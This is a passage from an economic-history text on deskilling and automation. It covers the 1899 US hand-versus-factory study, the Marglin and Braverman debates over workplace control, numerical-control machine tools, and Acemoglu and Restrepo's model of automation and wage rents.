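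But a workforce of women does not prove that women had replaced skilled men. Before the factories, only women spun, and they worked at home. Mule spinning, one of the best-paid factory jobs, then became almost entirely male, partly because it took strength and partly because the men fought to keep women out. In Glasgow they attacked female spinners and their employers. Mechanization moved spinning from women to men, while hand spinners' wages fell and many rural women lost their work. Weaving is closer to Ure's account of women replacing skilled men, since men had outnumbered women at the handloom and both sexes worked the powerlooms. Neither case shows how much skill the work needed before and after mechanization.

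### Pairing hand operations with factory operations

A better test would compare the same operation done by hand and in a factory. In 1894 the US Congress ordered the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to find out how machinery had affected workers and costs. His department published the results in 1899, in almost 1,600 pages of tables that he admitted were too complicated for anyone to add up. In *De-skilling*, the economic historians Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) used a digital version of the tables to find out what had happened to skill.

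Wright's agents studied 672 products, 626 of them manufactured goods. For each one they visited a modern factory and listed every operation in order, with the tools, the source of power, and each worker's occupation, time and pay. They then found someone who made the same article by hand, or who had once done so, and listed those operations too. Next to each hand operation they wrote the number of the factory operation that did the same work. They scaled both lists to the same quantity. For example, they divided the times from a factory that made 300 garden rakes by 25 to get the times for a dozen.

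Most operations matched one to one, such as cutting out the linings of a shoe, but some did not. A shoemaker fixed the shank and attached the outer sole in two operations, with two kinds of awl, while a heavy sewing machine did both at once. Atack and colleagues treated each such group of operations as a single pair. They excluded operations that existed in only one of the two methods, and products whose hand method already used water or steam power. That left 4,398 pairs from 550 products.

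Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, found that factories took on average 17.2% of the time that hand production took for the same operation, so workers produced nearly six times as much per hour. They attribute only a quarter to a third of this gain to steam and water power. Only about 55% of the factory operations used power, and the rest were also much faster than the same operations done by hand production.

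### A hundred pairs of shoes

One of the products was 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, count 72 operations in the hand method and 173 in the factory, 80 of them driven by steam. The times and costs below come from the 1899 study and also appear in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time and Labor Costs in Manufacturing 100 Pairs of Shoes, 1923* (1924).

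| | By hand, 1863 | In a factory, 1895 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 371 |
| Operations | 72 | 173 |
| Hours for 100 pairs | 1,832 | 236 |
| Labour cost | $458.19 | $59.55 |
| Average pay per hour | 25.0 cents | 25.2 cents |

The shoemaker spent about 54 minutes on each pair carving a last, the wooden form on which he built the shoe. The factory bought lasts in standard sizes from outside suppliers, and the 236 hours exclude the suppliers' time, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

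Average pay per hour was the same under both methods, although from Babbage's principle one would expect it to be lower in the factory. Five men in the factory who cut out vamps, the front part of the upper, earned 27.5 cents an hour. Twelve women who sewed the vamps to the back parts on double-needle machines earned 25 cents, as much as the shoemaker had, and three young women who laced the uppers earned 10 cents. But the shoemaker's wage dates from 32 years earlier, in the middle of the Civil War. Testing Babbage's principle would require the wage of an all-round shoemaker in 1895, which the table does not include.

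If such a man would have earned 30 cents an hour, paying everyone in the factory his rate would have cost $70.83 for the 236 hours, so hiring cheaper people saved about $11 per 100 pairs. The 1,596 hours that the factory did not need would have cost $479 at the same rate. For this product, cheaper labour saved far less than the reduction in hours did.

### How often skill fell

The 1899 tables give occupations but no measure of skill. Atack and colleagues matched the 1,703 occupation titles to 1950 census codes and sorted them into white-collar workers, skilled craft workers, semi-skilled operatives and common labourers. The distinction between craft workers and operatives comes from Alba Edwards, a census official who defined skilled manual work as requiring long training or an apprenticeship, and semi-skilled work as requiring little or no training. Two of the researchers coded the titles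 separately and agreed on 94% of them.

They counted an operation as deskilled if operatives and labourers did a larger share of it in the factory than by hand. This happened in 35.7% of the pairs. Operatives and labourers already did more than half of the hand work, so many operations could not be deskilled. Where the hand method had used skilled workers, the factory used them less in roughly three-quarters of cases. The change was usually from a craft worker doing the whole operation by hand to an operative doing all of it in the factory.

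| Skilled craft workers' share of the working time | By hand | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that the factory powered | 44% | 8% |
| Operations that the factory did without power | 42% | 18% |
| All operations | 43% | 12% |

These averages give short and long operations equal weight. When operations are weighted by time, the craft workers' share falls less, from 36% to 16%.

Skilled workers lost ground even in operations that used no power, so steam cannot be the whole explanation. But a simple comparison of powered and unpowered operations may mislead, because factory owners chose which operations to power. They probably chose those where a machine would save the most, and these operations may have differed in other ways that affected who did them.

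To get around this, Atack and colleagues needed an instrument, which is something that made power more likely but did not depend on the owner's choice. They used the verbs in the descriptions of the hand operations. A team member who knew the history of technology received only a list of the verbs, without the tables, and marked the verbs for work that a machine could have done somewhere in the world by 1900. Cutting, sewing, smoothing, stitching and conveying were among the most common verbs judged possible to mechanise, and making, putting, overseeing, finishing and marking were among those judged impossible. An operation with a "possible" verb was about 32 percentage points more likely to use power than others in the same product. The researchers then checked how much more often skill fell in those operations.

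By this method, using power made a fall in skill about 10 percentage points more likely. Since 55.3% of the factory operations used power, it accounts for 5.6 of the 35.7 points (0.101 × 0.553), or about 16%. The simple comparison gives 7%. With the usual margin for sampling error, the share could be anywhere from about 4% to 27%.

The verbs may be an imperfect instrument. Cutting and stitching are repetitive, so a manufacturer could have given them to a less skilled worker even without an engine. If so, the 16% estimate includes deskilling that would have happened without power and is too high.

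### Division of labour or machinery

Atack and colleagues also compared products with one another and added other differences between hand and factory production. The strongest factor was the share of a product's operations that the average worker did, which fell from 49% by hand to 9% in the factory. This finer division of labour accounts for about 46% of the fall in skill. Production runs, typically 15 times as large in the factory, account for another 17%. Power accounts for 8% in this version, and the estimate is no longer clearly different from zero.

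Atack and colleagues do not claim that these other figures are causal, since they had no instrument for the division of labour. Part of the link may also come from how they measured skill. When one shoemaker made the whole shoe, all of his operations counted as skilled, including lacing. When a factory gave the lacing to an 18-year-old, measured skill fell, although lacing was no easier than before. Such cases fit Babbage's principle, because the manufacturer stops paying a craftsman's wage for work that never needed a craftsman. But the operation itself was not deskilled in the strict sense, and the 35.7% includes both these cases and ones in which a machine replaced a difficult manual skill.

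Occupation titles can also understate skill. The most common title, "machine hand", counts as semi-skilled whatever the machine. A 1912 account of shoemaking describes a man who trimmed leather on a revolving blade and had to turn the shoe at great speed without cutting into the upper. The work took skill and close attention, but his title would place him among the operatives. The codes also date from half a century after the work.

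Wright's staff looked for factories with the most advanced methods, and their products were not a representative sample, so the tables probably overstate how far skill fell in manufacturing as a whole. They found hand workshops still operating for only about a quarter of the products. For the rest, they relied on old records and on people who remembered the work. The hand figures were on average 27 years older than the factory ones, and one set dates from 1813. People may have remembered the old methods as slower or more skilled than they were. The study also compares workplaces and does not follow individual workers, so it contains no evidence that workers lost skills they once had.

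The paired operations also leave out work that the factories created. About a third of factory operations, taking 16% of the working time, had no equivalent in the hand method. They included running steam engines, supervising other workers and inspecting finished goods. Some of this work needed considerable skill, so the loss of skill in the old operations overstates the loss in the factory's work as a whole.

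Steam engines explain a modest part of the fall in skill, much of which occurred in operations that used no engine. The division of labour had begun to spread well before steam power did, as canals and railways opened larger markets and made it worth employing many people on one product. A factory owner with a large market but no engine would still have had Babbage's reason to split the work, which was to hire cheaper workers for the easier tasks.

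However, the effects of machinery and the division of labour are hard to separate completely. Atack and colleagues suggest that powered machines made each operation quicker to learn, and so made it cheaper to give every operation its own worker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics described how the division of labour in shoemaking began with hand work and grew much faster once machines arrived. Some of the effect attributed to the division of labour may therefore be due to machinery. A firm that buys a machine today can also reorganise the work around it, as the shoe factories did.

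## Is control over workers the motive? The deskilling debate

Babbage argued that manufacturers divide work because less skilled people cost less per hour. Critics of the factory suspect that employers also want control over when people work, how fast and by what method. Workers who alone know how to do a job can keep some of that control, so an employer might prefer simpler jobs even where they save nothing in wages. Two Americans made this case in 1974. The economist Stephen Marglin applied it to the first English factories, and Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, applied it to twentieth-century factories and offices.

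### Marglin and the first factories

Before factories, many English textile workers spun or wove at home. Under what historians call the putting-out system, merchants brought them wool or cotton, collected the yarn or cloth and paid by the piece. Marglin (1974) argued in *What Do Bosses Do?* that this system had already taken one kind of control from workers. A family that only spun had no finished product to sell and depended on the few merchants nearby, though it still controlled its hours.

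1. Cottage workers chose how long to work, and when pay rose many of them took more leisure.
2. They kept the merchant's materials at home, where they could steal some or hide bad work.
3. Supervision under one roof stopped both, which raised the owner's profit even if the tools stayed the same.
4. Early factories often did use the same tools as the cottages.

He concluded that factories succeeded because owners took control of the work, and that better machines had little to do with it.

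The third step depends on what counts as efficient. Marglin calls a method technologically superior only if it produces more output from the same inputs, including labour. A spinner who works 60 hours a week instead of 45 and makes a third more yarn is no more productive per hour, but a merchant with orders to fill is better off.

Some good evidence supports the fourth step. In woollen spinning, factories and cottages both used the jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once, until well into the nineteenth century. Benjamin Gott, a Yorkshire manufacturer, ran spinning and weaving rooms without water or steam power for 25 years. Other employers gathered handlooms into sheds, a few of which held 150 or 200 looms. These cases show that supervision could be profitable by itself, but not how often it was. The historian Marglin relied on for the sheds thought they were never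 the main form of cotton weaving.

The economic historian David Landes replied in 1986 that only powered machinery could beat cottage industry on cost. Langlois (2020), in *The Coevolution of Technology and Organisation in the Transition to the Factory System*, explains why cottage industry was so cheap. Rural families accepted low pay because they had spare time between farming seasons and grew some of their own food. They also owned their tools, so merchants had few fixed costs when trade was slack, and merchants allowed for theft by paying less. Langlois agrees with Landes that factories won by being more efficient, but he thinks the underlying cause was the growth of markets, which made it worth spending heavily on equipment and organisation to produce in volume.

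Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, criticized both sides. Landes wrote that workers hardly resisted the early textile machines, but crowds destroyed jennies in 1767 and 1769 and attacked ten factories in 1779. He also treated the water frame, Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, as a factory machine from the start, but Berg cites evidence that families could have turned a small version by hand at home. Arkwright's partnership licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made sense only in a water-powered mill. The partnership probably set this minimum because cottagers would have copied a small version and ignored the patent. In this case, an owner's wish to control an invention, rather than workers, shaped the technology.

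A weaver in a shed used the same loom as at home and needed the same ability, so none of this concerns skill directly. Skill enters Marglin's argument earlier, with the division of labour under the merchants. In *Knowledge and Power*, Marglin (1984) restated his view that the detailed division of labour owed more to the control it gave capitalists than to efficiency gains that everybody shared. Deskilling jobs would then be a way to limit workers' outside options. Berg's evidence suggests that narrow tasks were not enough to do this. Some merchants dominated a district, often because the workers owed them money. But in the Lancashire cotton trade of the mid-eighteenth century, workers were scarcer and merchants had to compete for them, so workers doing equally narrow tasks had more say over their terms.

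### Why workers accepted discipline

Owners of nineteenth-century cotton mills fixed the hours and fined people for talking, singing or looking out of the window. Many large workshops of the period had no such rules. In hand knitting, for example, the owner rented out machines by the week and let the knitters come and go. In *Factory Discipline*, Clark (1994) asked what mill owners gained from this discipline. The usual answer is that it kept workers coordinated, since a mill with divided work might stop whenever one person was absent.

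In a 2003 teaching version of the study, Clark tested whether coordination explains factory discipline by comparing two imaginary weaving mills, each of which gets 66 hours a week from every worker. One has fixed hours, eleven a day for six days. The other opens for 13.2 hours a day and lets workers choose when to come. The second mill spends more on heating, steam and supervision, and keeps larger stocks of half-finished work so that nobody has to wait. Clark puts the extra cost at about 3% of the wage bill. Real factories paid about 17% more per piece than workers earned for the same work outside, so the savings from coordination were far too small to explain why discipline was profitable.

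Factory workers also earned about 60% more per week. Dividing 1.6 by 1.17 gives 1.37, so they must have produced over a third more. Clark explains the profit from this extra work with a simple formula:

w = v × e − F

Here w is the weekly wage, e is the amount of work done, v is the value of each unit of work, and F is the weekly cost of the machine. Suppose a weaver adds 135 pence of value a week on a machine that costs 35 pence, which leaves 100 pence for her wage. Clark gives about this ratio for power weaving in 1840. If she does a third more work, she adds 180 pence and the machine still costs 35, which leaves 145. Her employer can pay her 45% more per week and 9% more per piece. Without the machine cost, the rate per piece could not rise. At these figures the saving on machinery covers only about half of the 17% premium, so the rest would have to come from spreading other overheads,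 such as the building and the engine.

The fines also suggest that owners wanted more effort. A typical fine for arriving five minutes late was two hours' pay. Clark calculates that charging latecomers nine minutes' pay each would have covered the cost of keeping a mill open an extra hour for them, even if only a tenth of the workers used it. The pattern across industries fits this explanation, because trades with little machinery often stayed relaxed about working hours however finely they divided the work. A piece of pottery could pass through 29 pairs of hands, yet a potter said in 1931 that there was no set time for starting or stopping. In the pin factories of Warrington in 1843, workers came and went as they pleased, and fewer than half turned up on Mondays. The division of labour that Babbage admired evidently did not require owners to control workers' time.

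Clark disagrees with Marglin that discipline exploited workers. The parish of Manchester had 182 working cotton mills in 1838, so a worker who disliked one employer could walk to another. He argues that workers "effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder" because they lacked the self-control to earn as much on their own. He compares them to dieters, who see no difference from any single mouthful. He admits that this explanation is speculation. It has to explain why workers needed fines when a weekly quota could have produced the same output with more freedom.

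Marglin doubted that the choice meant much. In his view, inventors designed for factories because patents were easier to enforce there, and the alternatives then disappeared. About 250,000 people went on weaving cotton at home despite very low pay, which suggests how much they disliked the mills. Both writers nevertheless agree that owners used discipline to get more work without better technology. Some modern economists read Marglin as saying that bosses only take a share of output and add nothing to it. Klein's *Do Bosses Matter?* (2012) cites against him a study by Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, which found that supervisors have a large effect on what their workers produce. But Marglin thought supervision raised output by raising effort, so this finding does not contradict him.

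### Braverman and Taylor

Marglin argued that factory owners wanted control over workers' time. Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), argued that control over knowledge mattered most, which ties the motive much more closely to deskilling. His argument has four premises.

1. An employer buys hours of a person's time, and the work those hours yield depends on the worker's effort.
2. Workers who alone know how to do a job can decide its pace and method.
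3. Managers can collect that knowledge, plan each operation themselves and leave workers only to follow instructions.
4. People who only follow instructions cost less and have less power to resist.

Braverman concluded that capitalist firms tend to separate planning work from doing it ("conception" from "execution"), which lowers the skill most jobs need. The firm can then pay lower wages, which is the saving Babbage described. It also gains control over workers, which it would want even if wages stayed the same.

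His main example was Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who promoted "scientific management". In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Taylor told managers to gather their workers' traditional knowledge, turn it into rules, and give each worker written instructions with a time allowed for every task. Taylor's best-known case is a labourer who loaded iron at the Bethlehem steelworks. Once a supervisor told him when to lift, walk and rest, his load rose from 12.5 to 47.5 tons a day and his pay from $1.15 to $1.85, so the labour cost per ton fell from about 9 cents to about 4.

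Historians have since shown that Taylor embellished this story. Even if it were accurate, it would be a poor example of deskilling, since carrying iron needed little skill. His work on metal cutting suits Braverman's argument better. Machinists had relied on experience to choose the speed of the lathe and the depth of the cut. Taylor spent 26 years testing twelve variables that affect these choices, and his colleagues built slide rules that gave the settings. A planning office could then put the speed on an instruction card, and somebody with less experience could run the lathe.

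Braverman also traced this process in offices, where a small group of privileged male clerks gave way to large numbers of women doing subdivided work. The sociologist Theo Nichols called this one of the most effective parts of the book. But he thought Braverman made deskilling look like a necessary feature of capitalism and managers' control look more complete than it was. Employers can also weaken workers without simplifying their jobs, by duplicating the same job in several countries, breaking unions or drawing union leaders into agreements.

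Taylor's methods also appealed to people who wanted to abolish capitalism. In 1918 Lenin wrote that workers could run the Taylor system themselves, and that it would help cut the day to six hours of physical work, plus four spent running the state. So someone could favour separating planning from doing simply because they expected it to save labour. This does not show that American employers had the same motive, and Lenin paid little attention to how the system would affect the gap between mental and manual work.

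### Control through broader jobs

Firms do not always prefer narrow jobs, as they would if they wanted only obedience. In the late 1970s, the economist Andrew Friedman distinguished two strategies, both of which leave managers with the final say. Under direct control, managers plan the work closely and supervise it, much as Taylor advised. Under responsible autonomy, they give workers some discretion and try to win their loyalty.

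Nichols repeats a case from the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, which processed telephone bill payments like a production line. Twenty people shared nine small operations, such as separating cheques from invoice cards and comparing the amounts. The company then gave each worker the whole process for particular customers, and needed only fourteen people. It could now trace any mistake a customer noticed to the person responsible, so it needed less supervision. The jobs became broader, as they did in the upstairs department of Cabot Bank, and management learned more about each worker's performance. Workers did not always like broader jobs. A chemical worker whose employer had tried such a scheme told researchers, "I never feel 'enriched' – I just feel knackered."

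Michael Burawoy, a sociologist who took a job as a machine operator in an American engine factory, found another way workers came to cooperate. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), he described how operators on piece rates treated the daily quota as a game, working hard to beat it and taking pride in the tricks they used. A game needs some uncertainty and some room for skill, so an employer who planned every movement would have spoiled it. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, whom Nichols quotes, had seen a further risk for employers. Once a worker's movements become automatic, his mind is free, and he may have rebellious thoughts because he knows that someone wants to turn him into a "trained gorilla".

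These objections do not rule out the control motive, but they weaken the prediction that Braverman drew from it. If a firm can gain control either by simplifying jobs or by enlarging them, then both falling and rising skill fit the theory. The theory is testable only if it specifies in advance when firms will do each. Friedman made a start by arguing that firms grant autonomy to the workers they most need to keep and supervise the others directly.

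The evidence for a general fall in skill was also weak. Kenneth Spenner's 1983 review of the American research noted that case studies often found jobs becoming less skilled, while studies of large samples found little change or a small rise. Paul Attewell complained in 1987 that the thesis relied too heavily on case studies, and a study of a declining craft misses the skilled jobs that appear elsewhere. Average expertise also barely changed in the task data for 1980 to 2018.

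Measurement explains part of the disagreement. Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, points out that employers and researchers often label very complex work as unskilled because the people who do it have low status. A union can also push a job into a higher grade without any change in the work. These labels affect both case studies and national statistics. Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, noted that large-sample research had not properly examined whether more mechanised industries have different kinds of jobs.

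### Numerically controlled machine tools

The best-known test case comes from machining, Taylor's trade. In 1945, a machinist cutting a part on an ordinary machine tool read the drawing, chose the cutter and its speed, clamped the metal in place and turned the handwheels that guided the cut. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to make the machine move by itself.

In record-playback, a machinist cut the first part by hand while a device recorded the machine's movements on tape. Playing back the tape made the machine repeat them. In numerical control, a programmer in an office instead worked out the cutter's path from the drawing and put it on tape as a list of positions and speeds. Modern Machine Shop, a trade magazine, describes an early system called the Digimatic. Its "planning desk" had a computer and a tape recorder, and a control unit on the milling machine read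 the tape and drove three motors, one for each direction of movement.

Numerical control won out over record-playback. The historian David Noble argued that managers' wish for control was an important reason, in the essay *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) and the book *Forces of Production* (1984). General Electric, which developed record-playback, had gone through the largest strike in its history in 1946. Its managers saw it as a defect that the method still needed a machinist to make the recording. Numerical control moved the decisions off the shop floor, and its promoters sold it as a "management system". According to Noble, it performed poorly for years and cost too much for small private firms. It survived because the US military spent $62 million on developing it.

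A hypothetical example shows what proponents of this argument need to prove. A firm wants 100 copies of a part that takes four hours to cut. It pays machinists and programmers $30 an hour, and the operators who load the automatic machine $20.

| | Record-playback | Numerical control |
|---|---|---|
| Work to make the tape | 4 hours of a machinist | 12 hours of a programmer |
| Cost of that work | $120 | $360 |
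| Machine time used for recording | 4 hours | none |
| Operators' pay for 100 parts | $8,000 | $8,000 |

Having machinists cut all 100 parts by hand would cost $12,000. Both designs deskill the operator's job to the same degree and save $4,000 by letting less skilled people run the machine, so Babbage's principle cannot explain a preference for either. They differ in who makes the tape, and in this example the firm that chooses numerical control pays $240 more for it. The firm might be paying that to stop needing machinists. But if an hour of machine time is worth $60, recording costs $240 in lost production and the two methods cost the same. Without figures like these from real workshops, nobody can tell the managers' motive from the choice alone.

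There was also a technical reason to choose numerical control. *Numerical Control Programming*, an engineering text, names the US Air Force as the main force behind the technology and links its interest to the higher speeds that jet engines made possible. Faster aircraft needed parts with complicated curves, and where a machinist cannot cut the shape by hand there is nothing to record. This fits Noble's point about military money but not his point about labour, because the Air Force wanted better parts and could pay for them. The Air Force's needs explain less well why firms with simpler products later bought the same kind of machine. A shortage of skilled machinists may have mattered for those firms. EBSCO's *Firms Begin Replacing Skilled Laborers with Automated Tools* lists both the postwar strikes and the shortage as reasons why managers turned to automation. Either one gives an employer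 reason to depend less on skilled workers, since a shortage raises their wages and a strike interrupts their work.

### Who wrote the programs

In many plants, managers left programming on the shop floor even where they could have moved it elsewhere, which counts against the view that their purpose was control. Numerically controlled machines did not run themselves, as Noble himself stressed, and operators still had to step in when a cut went wrong. Later machines had an attached computer that let the operator record movements or correct a program on the spot, restoring much of what record-playback had offered.

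Norwegian law required employers to work with unions when introducing new technology. In the Norwegian case Noble describes, every operator learned to program, and the programmers learned to work with operators so that they could make adjustments together. The machine itself evidently did not determine who wrote the programs.

Maryellen Kelley surveyed American metalworking plants in the late 1980s and found that who wrote the programs varied widely there too. Some plants kept programming in the office, some left it to the operators, and others shared it between them. Operators were more likely to write programs in small plants with a simple organisation. This seems to favour the control motive, since large firms have more to fear from strikes. But a large firm also has enough programming work to employ a full-time specialist, while a small shop that makes a few parts of many kinds may find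 it quicker to let the operator do it. Chiles (1986), in a British thesis on the same machines, set out both possibilities for testing. The first hypothesis was that large companies use numerical control to control operators, and the second was that subcontractors leave programming to the shop floor to make use of the operators' initiative.

Researchers had by then changed their minds about the machines several times. Adler and Borys (1989), in *Automation and Skill*, divided the research into three generations. Adler (1987), in *Automation and skill*, judged that the newest studies, from several countries, pointed to a rise in skill, because firms got the best results from automation when it enhanced people's skills. He added that this conclusion requires a broader idea of skill that includes responsibility. An operator who watches an expensive machine has more responsibility than one at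 a cheap lathe, but may need less ability to cut metal. So a researcher can find a rise or a fall in skill at the same machine, depending on which of these counts.

Hardly any of this research concerns skill erosion. Hagler, an engineer writing for a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, calls numerical control an extension of the craftsman because a program preserves his experience and judgement indefinitely. The firm keeps that knowledge, but a young operator who has only loaded finished programs does not get the practice that produced it. Studies of who writes the programs cannot show what operators have forgotten or never learned.

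### Telling control from cost

For a firm that wants profit, control over workers is mostly a way to lower costs. Disciplined workers get more output from a machine, and replaceable workers have less power to demand higher pay. A firm may simplify a job because the simpler method costs less at the same pace of work and rates of pay. Or it may do so because the method weakens workers' influence over pace and pay, which lets the firm speed up work or hold down wages. A manager might also want authority for its own sake and accept lower profit to get it.

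Comparing supervised and unsupervised people who use the same tools can isolate the effect of supervision on pace. Clark's figures for factory and cottage workers do this reasonably well, though factory owners may have hired more industrious people. Early twentieth-century experiments avoided that problem by studying the same workers under different rules. In one, eight people on piece rates produced 7.6% more on days when they had to keep silent, and they disliked those days. But these comparisons are about effort, and they do not show that anyone made a job less skilled to get more of it.

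A good test of whether firms deskill jobs for control would compare plants that make similar products, pay similar wages and can buy the same machines, but differ in how strongly their workers can resist. If plants with a history of strikes took programming away from operators more often, cost at a given pace and wage could not explain it. Kelley's survey is the closest of these studies to that design, but its plants differed in size and in the kind of work they did. Managers' statements are also useful, and General Electric's objection to record-playback is among the most direct. But it comes from one company, and a salesman who promises a "management system" may be telling managers what he thinks they like to hear.

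A firm that knowingly gave up profit to keep its authority would be the clearest evidence that managers value control for its own sake. Noble thought the early history of numerical control came close to providing such evidence, but military contracts paid for much of the development, and record-playback was never used in ordinary production long enough for anyone to compare the costs. Someone could test the idea by comparing the Norwegian plants' costs with those of similar plants where only the office wrote programs. If operators who programmed did the work as cheaply, managers elsewhere were either mistaken about the costs or kept programming in the office for reasons other than cost.

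Even when an employer installs a new machine after a strike, control over workers may not be the motive. A union that wins higher pay for machinists makes their skill more expensive and their employer more dependent on them, so the employer has a reason to replace them whether he cares about authority or only about the wage bill.

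## Automating the tasks in which workers earn more than their outside option

An employer with expensive unionised machinists can save money by giving their work to a machine, even if no job becomes easier. The employer no longer pays the machinists' rents, the part of their pay above their outside option, whereas Babbage's saving comes from paying less for easy work.

### Why some jobs pay rents

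Scarce know-how is one source of rents. A technician may be the only person who can keep an ageing press running. If a replacement would need six months to learn the job, she can ask for part of what the firm would lose in that time. Her knowledge is useless to other employers, so it doesn't raise her outside option. A skill that many employers want, such as welding, raises the outside option along with the pay, so a welder may be well paid without earning any rent.

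Unions can negotiate wages above what their members could earn elsewhere, and licensing rules can raise pay by keeping competitors out of a trade. Employers may also choose to pay more. For example, an employer who cannot watch a night guard may pay him $5 an hour more than other jobs do, so that the guard has something to lose if he is caught sleeping. Economists call this higher pay an efficiency wage.

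High pay is not always a rent. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) excludes extra pay for danger or bad hours from rents, because it only makes up for the unpleasantness of the job. The paper also excludes high pay for specialised skill, so its definition is narrower than the one used here for the technician.

### A machine that pays the firm and costs the economy

Suppose a welder earns $30 an hour in a unionised car plant, her outside option is $20, and a robot can do an hour of her work for $26. The firm compares the robot with her wage and saves $4 by buying it. The effect on the economy's total output depends instead on what she could produce elsewhere. If her next employer pays her what she produces, the economy spends $26 to free an hour of work worth $20 and ends up $6 poorer. This loss is the welder's $10 pay cut minus the firm's $4 saving.

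The next table applies these prices to a plant that replaces four of its ten welders. An hour of welding sells for $30, so the plant breaks even at first.

| Each hour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Welders at the plant | 10 | 6 |
| Value of the plant's output | $300 | $300 |
| Wages | $300 | $180 |
| Robots | none | $104 |
| Plant's profit | none | $16 |
| Output per hour worked at the plant | $30 | $50 |
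| What the other four produce in new jobs | none | $80 |
| Total output, less the cost of the robots | $300 | $276 |

Output per hour worked at the plant rises by two-thirds. Even across the whole economy, the same ten people now produce $380 worth of goods an hour instead of $300. But $104 of that is spent on robots, which leaves 8% less than before for everything else. Gross domestic product would still rise, because it counts the making of robots as output.

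A robot that costs between $20 and $30 an hour benefits the firm but not the economy. If it costs less than $20, both gain, and if it costs more than $30, the firm does not buy it.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument depends on rents that do not fully adjust. The welder would rather take $25 than lose her job, and at $25 the firm would have no reason to buy the robot. If pay could fall freely, the firm would therefore use the robot only as a threat. She would lose at least $4 an hour to her employer, but the economy would lose nothing. Rents plausibly do not fully adjust where a national union contract or a licensing rule fixes pay, or where the employer set pay high to secure effort and would lose that effort by cutting it.

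Output per worker can also rise faster than pay when workers earn no rents. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI always raises output per worker, but it raises the wage only if AI does not substitute too easily for labour. With the paper's figures, 10% more AI raises output per worker by about 1.4% and the wage by about 0.35%.

### So-so automation

Economists call automation "so-so" when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces. Suppose the welder makes $20 at the plant and could make $20 elsewhere, so she earns no rent. If the robot costs $19, the firm buys it and saves $1. A robot that cost $5 would also displace her but would save $15, which could lower the price of cars, raise sales and create work for other people. For the same amount of work taken from welders, a robot that saves more may therefore do more to make up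 for the harm.

So-so automation could explain why wages changed a lot while productivity grew slowly. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) estimates large changes in wage inequality alongside modest productivity gains, using a model without rents. In that model, automation can never make the economy as a whole poorer, because a firm buys a machine only if it costs less than the worker's time is worth. When workers earn rents, a so-so machine can make the economy poorer, as the $26 robot does.

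In *Study*, an article for MIT News, Dizikes (2026) gives call-centre technology as an example of a system a firm might adopt to cut wages even though it makes the business less productive. "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity," Acemoglu told him. This is true of productivity in the broad sense, with all inputs valued at what they could produce elsewhere, but output per hour worked at the firm would normally rise.

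### American wages from 1980 to 2016

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model divides the economy's work into tasks, as the expertise model does. Each group of workers has a base wage, and some tasks pay a premium above it, called a rent, for reasons unrelated to skill. Firms hire for those tasks only until another hour of work is worth no more than its high wage, so too few people do them and many more would like to. When a new technology can do some tasks, firms use it wherever it costs less than the wage. If the technology suits high-rent and low-rent tasks equally well, firms automate more of the high-rent ones.

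For a single group of workers, and ignoring the knock-on effects on other groups, the result for total factor productivity is:

change in productivity = s × δ × [(1 + ρ) × π − ρ]

Here s is the group's share of the economy's income, and δ is the share of its work that machines take over. π is the proportion by which the machines cut the cost of that work, and ρ is the proportion by which pay for the automated tasks exceeded the group's average. If comparable welders earn $20 on average, ρ is 0.5 for the welder on $30. The machine saves $4 of that $30, so π is 4/30, or about 0.133. The expression in brackets is 1.5 × 0.133 − 0.5, or −0.3, which is the $6 loss as a fraction of $20.

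To estimate these quantities, Acemoglu and Restrepo sorted Americans into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. For each of 49 industries, they calculated how much of the fall in labour's share of income was associated with the spread of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. They then divided the lost work among the groups according to how much routine work each had done in 1980. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15% to 20% of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

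Groups that lost 10 percentage points more of their tasks saw their pay fall by about 20% relative to others. To find out how much of this was lost rent, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared losses at different pay levels within each group. The lowest-paid members probably earned no rents, so their pay should fall only because there is less demand for the group as a whole. Higher-paid members should lose more, because some of them drop out of high-rent jobs. Losses should be smaller at the very top, where some people hold jobs that no machine can yet do. Wages followed this pattern. For the same 10 points of lost tasks, they fell by about 16% in the lower part of each group, by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles, and by less than that at the 99th.

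They also estimated rents in other ways, which gave a wide range of figures for how much extra the automated jobs had paid.

| Sign of a rent | Extra pay in automated jobs |
|---|---|
| Larger wage falls above the 30th percentile of a group | 37% |
| Higher pay in some industries and occupations for similar people | 39% |
| Pay that people lost after an employer laid them off | 20% |
| Few people leaving for another job | 28% |
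| Few people quitting into unemployment | 45% |

Quit rates help distinguish pay above a worker's outside option from extra pay for danger, because people have no special reason to stay in a job that pays more only because it is dangerous. Acemoglu and Restrepo settle on 35%.

With that figure, they estimate that automation accounts for 52% of the rise since 1980 in inequality between groups' average pay. Lower demand for some groups' work accounts for 42 percentage points, and lost rents for the other 10. Within the groups most exposed to it, automation narrowed pay differences, because the best-paid members lost most.

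The cost savings from automation would have raised total factor productivity by 3% over the whole period, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 90% of this gain, or 60% if the extra pay in automated jobs was 20% instead of 35%. Automation therefore added between 0.3% and 1.3%, while American total factor productivity grew by about 30% in all. In the main estimate, automation raised gross domestic product by 14.4% but consumption by only about 0.5%, because most of the additional output went into equipment. The number of workers in the model is fixed, so output per worker also rose by 14.4% with almost no gain in consumption, as in the car plant.

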